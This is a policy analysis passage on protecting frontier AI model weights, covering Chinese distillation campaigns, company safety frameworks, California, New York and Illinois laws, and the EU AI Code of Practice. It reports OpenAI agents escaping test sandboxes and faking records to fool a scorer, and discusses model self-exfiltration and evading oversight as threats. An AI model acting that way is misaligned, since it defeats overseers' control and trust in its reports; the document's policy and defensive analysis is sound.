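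Some of the traffic has also become harder to recognize. In February, Anthropic could look for thousands of similar questions aimed at one skill. It later found that Moonshot had been forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in ten days, and presenting Claude's answers as the work of Moonshot's Kimi model. These requests looked like ordinary use because real customers had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

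The US government made its own accusation on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the six companies named in the advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

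The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The three that Anthropic accused in February had not commented either when TechInformed covered the story. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations baseless and distillation a common practice. It accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies distill Chinese models too, and objected to the "broad geographic restrictions" in some American companies' terms.

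The point about common practice doesn't answer the main charge. The agencies accept distillation as a technique but object to the false accounts and the breach of the developers' terms. The ministry makes a better argument in its earlier statement on Moonshot's Kimi K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), which points out that Chinese models have appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. Distillation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of such a model. It could still have improved the final stages of training, because a distiller can act quickly. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

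The two American accounts also differ slightly on which Claude models Moonshot distilled. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, according to the advisory, Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on general sale at the time. Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line, and doesn't mention Fable in its account of Moonshot.

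It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation happened. Anthropic traced accounts through payment details, network addresses and, in Moonshot's case, the public profiles of senior staff, and other companies saw the same actors on their own services. But Anthropic competes with the accused companies, and outsiders can't examine its logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the student models improved.

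### Which safeguards survive

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of filters, account checks and monitoring, which are separate from the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also warned in April that distillation can remove the guardrails that, in the administration's view, keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

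However, the new developer of a distilled model can add safeguards. DeepSeek is one of the accused companies, and its unaltered V4.1 Flash model refused most harmful requests in Prime Intellect's tests. The larger problem is that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can remove those refusals.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen access | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The complete model, to run and edit freely | The model's answers | Training data that gives another model some of the same abilities |
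| Can the developer cut it off? | No | Yes, once it finds the account | It can block new requests but can't recall saved answers or the new model |
| Which of the developer's safeguards survive? | Refusal training, until someone removes it | Refusal training, plus any filters and logs on that route | No filters, account checks or logs; any refusals depend on the new model's training |
| Which defences help most? | Limits on copying and moving the file | Account security, including at suppliers | Identity checks, detection across accounts, limits on visible reasoning |

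Safety filters meant to stop criminals can sometimes protect against distillation as well. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. These safeguards protected only Fable, and a distiller can choose among several developers, so strong protection at one may send it to another.

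Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. The advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way to know their answers were worse. The practice could also distort safety testing. The agencies want providers to inform legitimate researchers, but a provider might not recognize an outside evaluator, who would then get a misleading picture of the model.

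These measures probably make distillation harder without ending it. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. Uren (2026) was already pessimistic in July, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Keeping a model off general sale has worked better so far, as Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos. But it also denies the model to nearly everyone who would use it well.

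### If open-weight models soon catch up

Some people doubt that closed weights are worth guarding when a similar model will soon be free to download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, is a good example of such a model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts it just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks.

The practical gap may be larger than the gap in scores. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot admitting to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models, and reports suspicions that Chinese developers train their models to do well on benchmarks. Differences in scores also don't translate directly into time. Still, a free model this close to the best ones on sale points to a gap of months rather than years, at least for public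 models.

A few months can make a difference. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders with early access need four months to repair them, and an open-weight model with the same skill appears after six. If the weights stay secure, the defenders finish two months before everyone else has the skill. If somebody steals the weights after one month, the thief has three months to exploit unrepaired flaws. Distillation could do similar damage without a theft. If it brought the open-weight model forward from month six to month three, attackers would have one month before the repairs were complete.

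This is roughly the plan behind Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected organisations. It depends on those organisations using the time well, and on an attacker not getting the model first. Defenders may never learn of a theft, whereas an open-weight release happens in public, so they know their head start is over and can study the same model.

The objection is therefore strongest for a model whose dangerous skills are already available in open-weight form. Expensive protection for such a model mostly benefits its developer's business. The objection is much weaker for unreleased or restricted models, which outsiders can't easily distill and which may be well ahead of anything on sale. A rival that stole the weights of one of these would gain the capability at once and could also distill the model without accounts, filters or limits. If the rival then published a model trained on the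 outputs, the gap between the stolen model and publicly available ones would shrink too.

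## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws built on them

A developer has to decide which of its models are dangerous enough to need strong protection, preferably before building them. Most leading developers have a safety framework that explains how they will decide. This is a public document describing the worst risks from their models and how the company plans to handle them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, based on an idea from METR, and sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, all covering deployment safeguards and eleven covering weight security. California and New York have since made such documents compulsory, so a company's statements about its weights can now have legal consequences.

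### One threshold, two requirements

A framework usually works as an if-then rule. The company names a dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, tests new models for it, and promises extra protection once a model has it. This protection includes deployment safeguards, meant to stop people from getting such help through the company's service, and security measures, meant to stop them from taking the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that people who take the weights may remove the safeguards, so the deployment safeguards depend on security.

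Google DeepMind's rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a good example because it names a security level and gives reasons for it. The rule works like this:

1. Staff study how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help, and set the threshold at the least a model would need to be able to do. Here, the model must help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
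2. Before a new leading model's first outside release, staff run "early warning" tests. They give the model tools and extra computing power so that they don't underestimate it. They also set an alert, which should go off if a model might cross the threshold before the next full assessment.
3. If the alert goes off, experts judge how close the model is to the threshold, and the company draws up a response.
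4. If the model has reached the threshold, its weights should have "Security level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states, such as background checks, a team for insider risk and round-the-clock incident response.
5. The company also builds deployment safeguards, tests whether people can get around them, and writes a safety case. An internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before outsiders can use the model.

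The security requirement applies even if the company never releases the model, which is sensible because unreleased models can also be stolen. The deployment requirement applies only if the company releases the model outside the company.

Google DeepMind adopted Security level 2+ for misuse risks in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It didn't choose a higher level because the people who would gain most from the model's help are probably less capable thieves than the criminal groups in RAND's third class. This reasoning assumes that the thief and the user are the same. But a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights for its own purposes and then lose control of them, or a criminal group could sell them. Google DeepMind lists a leak as a danger, and a leaked copy would reach the small groups it is worried about.

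The rule also allows Google DeepMind to go ahead below the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

An if-then rule only works if the company can put the required measure in place in time. A company can add a filter within days, but the SL5 draft covers buildings and chips that take years to prepare. A warning one assessment ahead leaves time to tighten access to the weights, but probably not to build a shielded data centre. A company that expects to need the higher levels therefore has to start preparing long before a test triggers the requirement.

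### Whom the companies plan to stop

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) responds to Californian and European law. The table compares both with Google DeepMind's framework and the July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
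|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that call for stronger weight security | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; faster or automated AI research |
| Attacker the company plans to stop | Its own ASL-3 standard, which leaves out sophisticated insiders; roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | None named | SL2+ for misuse, SL3 for faster AI research, SL4 for fully automated AI research |
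| A model that copies itself out | Mainly misalignment, with some monitoring for AI insiders | Loss of control, with sandboxing listed under insider threats | Security, in a single sentence |

OpenAI lists encryption, approval by several people, access logs and limits on how fast anyone can query the weights. It doesn't say which attackers these measures should stop, so a reader can't tell whether the company is preparing for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI could name a class of attacker, as Google DeepMind does, without revealing the details of its defences, which it has good reasons to keep secret.

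In its section on insider threats, OpenAI also writes that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default". Two months later, the agents in its July tests got out of their sandboxes through a service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's description may have been accurate, since the sandboxes had no direct connection, but the public could learn very little from it about whether a model could get out.

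On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra in the "Critical" category for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. OpenAI had not worked out what a Critical rating should require when it revised the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to two dangers, misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model itself, and gives test results for both. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with bait modelled on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after the bait 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

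OpenAI gives no such figure for the security of Astra's weights, and theft is not one of the two dangers it names. This gap is strange, because a model that can break into well-protected systems without human help would be extremely valuable to a thief.

OpenAI is preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. Moving the check from release to training would also help weight security, since a thief can take a half-trained model before anyone has tested it.

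Google DeepMind is the clearest of the three about self-exfiltration. It writes that security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself", and admits in a footnote that RAND's levels were not made for this case. It recommends specific security levels for AI research ability, but not for the capability most closely related to escape, a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. It watches for that capability and responds with risk assessments and, if necessary, monitoring of the model's reasoning. A model could therefore be good at evading its overseers for some time before Google DeepMind's rules recommended a particular level of protection for its weights.

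### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under this policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

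Anthropic called the required measures AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and each combined a deployment standard with a security standard. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its plans for the security standard, which it keeps in a public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), included temporary instead of permanent access to weights, approval by several people, and fake weights files as bait for intruders.

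In the same month, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that a biological or chemical catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works for everyone was a more likely cause than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but a single employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

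The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

As a result, Anthropic promises less weight security than it considers necessary. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". At that threshold, it plans to keep its own protection at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend it to more kinds of use. If models could automate AI research, Anthropic again recommends about SL4 for the industry, but its own commitments are to fund ambitious security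 research and log all critical development work.

In its recommendations for automated research, Anthropic also says a developer should restrict and monitor insiders with the highest access, "up to and including the company’s CEO", so that they can't get around an internal usage policy. The SL5 draft has no such provision. Because the recommendation combines a written limit on use with controls on the people in charge, it comes closer to a rule against diversion than anything in the other frameworks discussed here. It is only a recommendation, though, and Anthropic doesn't say who outside the company would enforce it.

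Anthropic also writes that parties bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This would be hard to achieve, since governments regularly spy on countries they have treaties with.

Anthropic still makes some firm promises, but they depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant rivals have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where several companies have similarly capable models and some are careless.

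*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, defends Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. One purpose of these policies was to make companies prepare protections quickly, since a company that had declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections would have a strong reason to get them ready. Anthropic now tries to create the same pressure with a public roadmap of goals and risk reports every three to six months.

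Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doesn't think this works, because a company can always convince itself when the stakes are high enough. He writes, "They decide what is a good argument." The requirement for an outside reviewer partly addresses this objection, but it applies only when a report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need. Anthropic's trust, which is meant to oversee the company, can also request a review.

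The argument about competitors is reasonable for weight security when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences. Google DeepMind similarly says the whole field must adopt SL4 together. The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because nobody else has an equivalent model to steal and that company's security alone determines whether a thief can get one.

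### How much of this an outsider can measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

Under their method, a company should name a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once the sign appears, and explain why that protection keeps the risk below a stated limit. For example, a rule might require the weights to withstand a staged attack by a team of a certain size once novices complete a certain share of a weapons task with the model's help. Google DeepMind's rule has this form, but it uses terms like "severe scale" that are hard to measure.

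The overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
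| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The measurable pairs belong to the part on analysis and thresholds, where even the combined best practices score only 39 percent. A company can improve its governance by copying a competitor or a bank, but it will find few good examples of a measurable security threshold.

These scores measure what companies promised in writing, not how well they protect anything, so a company with excellent security and a vague document would score badly. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. The assessment dates from December 2025, so it covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* but not OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* or the versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks compared above. Google DeepMind's new security level might raise its score a little. Anthropic's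 score could rise or fall, because the company has added outside review but has also replaced its lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid", with arguments.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. In the passage METR quotes, the law requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The requirement to comply gives the framework legal force that voluntary promises lacked.

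SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" presumably means that the developer hasn't published the weights for download, since otherwise a closed model would lose protection on the day it went on sale. The wording covers both hackers and employees, but whether a model counts as a "party" is less clear. A separate item does require the developer to describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 therefore treats theft as a cybersecurity problem and escape mainly as an oversight problem, though the framework must cover both.

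Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Accessing, changing or copying out a model's weights without authorization counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone was hurt. By then the stolen copy might have been in use for months, and it could be difficult to prove that it had caused the injury.

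A model's escape can also count as an incident if the loss of control causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report its July incident. The agents faked entries in their records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and they did so during a test designed to measure hacking.

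Under SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage, so the theft of a model worth billions to its developer is not in itself a catastrophe. This is consistent with a law about public safety.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of a developer's security. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as such a failure. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share, so the threat to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

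Companies can also limit which of their commitments the state can enforce. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic says the plan covers weight protection, but it is separate from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law and its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. Companies have good reasons to separate legal duties from ambitions, since they might otherwise stop publishing their ambitions. But the state may then be unable to penalize a company for missing its most demanding promises.

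New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. The word "escape" covered a model that left by itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states now require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, which describe each model's capabilities and risks.

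New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires outside audits, but the New York office's own staff could acquire the expertise to notice a weak framework.

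Illinois has a more direct rule in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Act requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to model weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. In California, a developer with weak security can comply by describing it honestly and doing what the description says. The Illinois duty to guard the weights should be harder to satisfy that way, though how much harder will depend on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Covering tampering is also useful, because an intruder who changes the weights can do harm without copying them, as the Prime Intellect case showed.

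### Leaving the level to the company

The best argument for letting companies choose their own security is that they can update it quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas the IAEA has only begun to revise its 2011 recommendations on physical protection. If a legislature had written a list of controls into law in 2025, the list might not have covered AI agents that attack the network they run on. Companies also know their own systems, and a framework lets each one find the cheapest way to stop a given attacker. Publishing the frameworks adds some pressure, because when one company commits to a measure, its competitors can't easily call it impractical.

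Covering security and safety in the same document also helps because it gives the people who test a model for dangerous abilities a direct way to demand better protection for its weights. A separate security department might base the level of protection on the model's commercial value and learn of the danger much later.

But a company can use the same flexibility to lower its standards. In California, a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company

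failed to provide "appropriate" security than that it fell short of a stated commitment to SL3. That incentive, as well as secrecy, may be why OpenAI names no attacker in its legal framework.

Several frameworks also measure risk relative to what competitors do, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken across companies. For example, if two companies each consider their security adequate as long as it matches the other's, both could stay at SL2 indefinitely without violating their frameworks, even if both believed SL4 was necessary. A state that checks only whether each company follows its own framework would find no violation.

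In its policy, Anthropic says that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough, and it wants the law to require at least one independent evaluator. For now, it commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which explicitly does not cover results. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic (2026) also calls for treating any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. That wording would include a model that copied itself out, so a developer would not have to work out who took the weights before reporting the incident.

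## The European Union: theft and self-exfiltration in one rulebook

The European Union already has a reporting rule much like the one Anthropic proposed. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges developers of the most powerful models to protect them, and a code of practice explains how. The code puts a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems in the same category as a disloyal employee. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties.

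### A short duty and a long code

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for its model and the model's physical infrastructure. A provider is a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The duty covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

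The article doesn't mention weights or explain what "adequate" means. Recital 115, an explanatory passage, is more specific. It mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, but not a model exfiltrating itself, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and revised the text after comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The final version came out in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts the Code's extensive cybersecurity measures with the Act, whose coverage of malicious misuse of AI agents is relatively limited.

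Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

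### Naming the attacker

Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protection should stop. This is the Code's version of a design basis threat, except that the company writes it instead of the state. The goal must cover at least two groups:

- "Non-state external threats" are hackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly the criminal group in RAND's SL3.
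- "Insider threats" are hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources. The examples include senior managers, researchers, industrial spies and "model self-exfiltration". Accidental leaks also count.

The Code doesn't require any provider to plan for foreign intelligence services, which it covers only if they count as "other expected threat actors". But a provider has to consider what its models can do now and will soon be able to do, so the developer of a model that can break into well-protected systems would struggle to explain why it expected no interest from states.

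The public may never see the goal, because a signatory puts it in a Model Report for the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that helps to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI names no attacker in its public framework, but it may have named one privately.

Including senior managers among the insiders is unusual, and brings the Code closer to a rule against diversion than California's law. The listed security measures still deal mainly with copying and sabotage, not with misuse by leaders. Another part of the Model Report may be more useful here, because it requires the provider to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing other models. This resembles the declaration a state makes to nuclear inspectors, because the AI Office can compare it with what the company later does. However, the declaration doesn't limit how the provider uses the model, and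 the provider can update it when its plans change.

The Code also lets a signatory stop applying the security measures once it has published the weights or securely deleted them. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Strong open-weight releases such as Kimi K3 could therefore exempt many older models. But a closed model might be weaker than Kimi K3 overall and still be better at one dangerous task. The Code doesn't specify how to compare two such models, so a provider that wanted to save money could choose a comparison that exempted its model.

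### The listed measures

| Aim | What the Code lists |
|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | A register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Protect stored and moving files | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory, confidential computing "as appropriate", limits on the rate of output |
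| Limit access | Approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; entry to data centres only for necessary staff |
| Stop human insiders | Background checks, training in how to recognise insider threats, few people with direct access |
| Stop a model from leaving | Sandboxes, such as virtual machines |

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. Signatories can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

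Most of this would suit a company preparing for criminals. The list doesn't include an isolated network, a two-person rule or a figure for the limit on output. A provider that names a state as a threat in its Security Goal must do whatever is necessary to stop that state, but the Code gives it little help in working out what that is, beyond mentioning the RAND study as guidance that a provider can compare itself with.

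Sandboxes are the only measure the Code lists specifically against self-exfiltration, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July 2026. Some of the other measures, such as encryption and alerts about copying, would also hinder a model trying to exfiltrate itself.

The Code's security testing rules are weaker for models than for employees. To check its defences against insiders, a signatory carries out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which checks whether employees follow the rules when tempted. The Code lists no equivalent security test for a model, such as giving it a decoy weights file and a chance to exfiltrate it. Its safety rules partly make up for this. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the assessment should consider whether the model can evade oversight or replicate itself. A provider could use these safety tests to decide how strong the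 sandbox has to be, but the Code leaves that decision to the provider.

Signatories must also stage frequent attacks on their own systems "as appropriate" and pay outsiders who find flaws in public-facing services. They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate. Each company judges this itself, and those with the weakest security teams may be the least able to judge it. If an outside reviewer writes a report, the company should send it to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

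### When a copy leaves

Suppose a signatory discovers on March 1, 2027 that a complete copy of its weights has gone to an outside server. The Code classes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company has five days to report it.

| Deadline | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| March 6 | An initial report with the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities |
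| April 3, and at least every four weeks after that | Updates, for as long as the incident is unresolved |
| July 9, if the company resolves the incident on May 10 | A final report, including an analysis of the root cause |

The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. An incident counts as resolved when the company has repaired the harm as far as possible and dealt with the remaining risk. The company can therefore close a theft case while the thief still has a copy of the weights.

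The deadline is the same whether a person or the model moved the weights. The Code defines (self-)exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The final report, however, must describe any model outputs that contributed to the incident and the inputs that led to them. That description would be the most important part of the report if the model exfiltrated itself, but would be short if a person stole the weights.

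Access alone is enough to require a report, so the company would have to report an agent that opened the weights file without permission but failed to send it anywhere. But diversion by the company's own leaders would not trigger this rule.

Cyberattacks must be reported within the same five-day limit. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so it would have had until July 25 to report it. California usually allows 15 days.

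The Code requires a report when the "involvement" of a model led to the breach. That clearly covers a model's escape, but a lawyer could argue that a stolen file was the target of the breach, not a cause of it. This argument would probably fail, because the Code's definition expressly covers unauthorised people and its introduction calls for the Code to be interpreted in line with its purpose.

The more serious problem is that the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not list the loss of weights. It lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a theft is not reportable until it has caused one of those harms, which would leave the EU with the same gap as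 California.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can require documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk or, in the worst case, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

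The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers whose worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion, which is thousands of times California's maximum for a single violation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an evaluation to include access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

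One of these powers conflicts with weight security. The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' work, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This is reasonable because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. But it also creates a route to the weights that the company's security team can't see. An intruder could use a stolen evaluator's login to take that route, much as the Mythos group used a contractor's login. The regulation requires outside experts to maintain "appropriate security protocols" but doesn't specify a security level. It would be safer to let a third party keep the logs and open them only if something went wrong.

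### Testing defences against states

Broad legal access is of little use without people who can judge what they find. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which cites a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides some support. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone and complained that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments.

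The EU also plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, but the added capacity should be operational only by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

By comparison, RAND describes a routine operation by a leading state as involving 100 specialists for a year. An inspector needs fewer people than the attacker but must know how such attackers work, and much of that knowledge is secret. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, so the intelligence services that track foreign hackers answer to national governments, and the Commission depends on what they choose to share. National authorities also vet the Commission staff who need to see classified information. Virkkunen's figures don't show how many people in the safety unit have passed that vetting.

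US secrecy laws could be a further obstacle. The Code lets a signatory remove information from its Model Report if national security laws require it. If the US government classified the details of how OpenAI or Anthropic defends itself against foreign spies, the AI Office would receive a report without the information it needed to assess those defences.

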